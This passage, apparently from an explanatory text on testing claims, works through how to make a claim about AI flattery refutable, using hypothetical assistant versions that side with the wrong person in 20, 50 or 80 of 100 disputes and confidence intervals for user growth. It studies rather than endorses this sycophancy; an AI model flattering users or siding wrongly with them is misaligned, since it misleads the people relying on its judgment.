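| Measure | Conversations in the third month divided by conversations in the first, for told and untold users |
| Date | January to March 2027 |
| Refuting result | The remainder raises the average number of disputes by less than 1 in 100 |

Leaving out any of these lets the critic or the company avoid refutation. If the claim doesn't name the population, a critic can switch from customers to employees whose firm chose the assistant for them, or from products in a market to answers in training. If it doesn't name the trait, the critic can always find some unpopular feature in a successful product. The date matters because a covariance describes only the period in which researchers measured it. By the following spring, the company may have retrained all three versions, or users' preferences may have changed.

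A result that refutes the claim has to allow for chance. Suppose the three versions side with the wrong person in 20, 50 and 80 disputes out of 100. Suppose also that growth among users who weren't told matches actual growth in the invented market, and growth among users who were told matches baseline growth. The remainder then raises the average by 5 disputes. A small study might estimate this increase at between −3 and 9. That range includes both zero and 5, so it neither supports nor refutes the claim, and the company couldn't cite it as proof that flattery is harmless. A larger study that put the increase between −0.6 and 0.8 would refute the claim, because even the top of the range is below the critic's threshold of 1.

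The same test would apply if the company claimed that flattery spreads only because informed users want it. An estimate between 3 and 7 would refute that claim, unless the message put people off for some reason other than the information it gave them. The researchers could check this by seeing whether the message also drove away users who already knew the right number.
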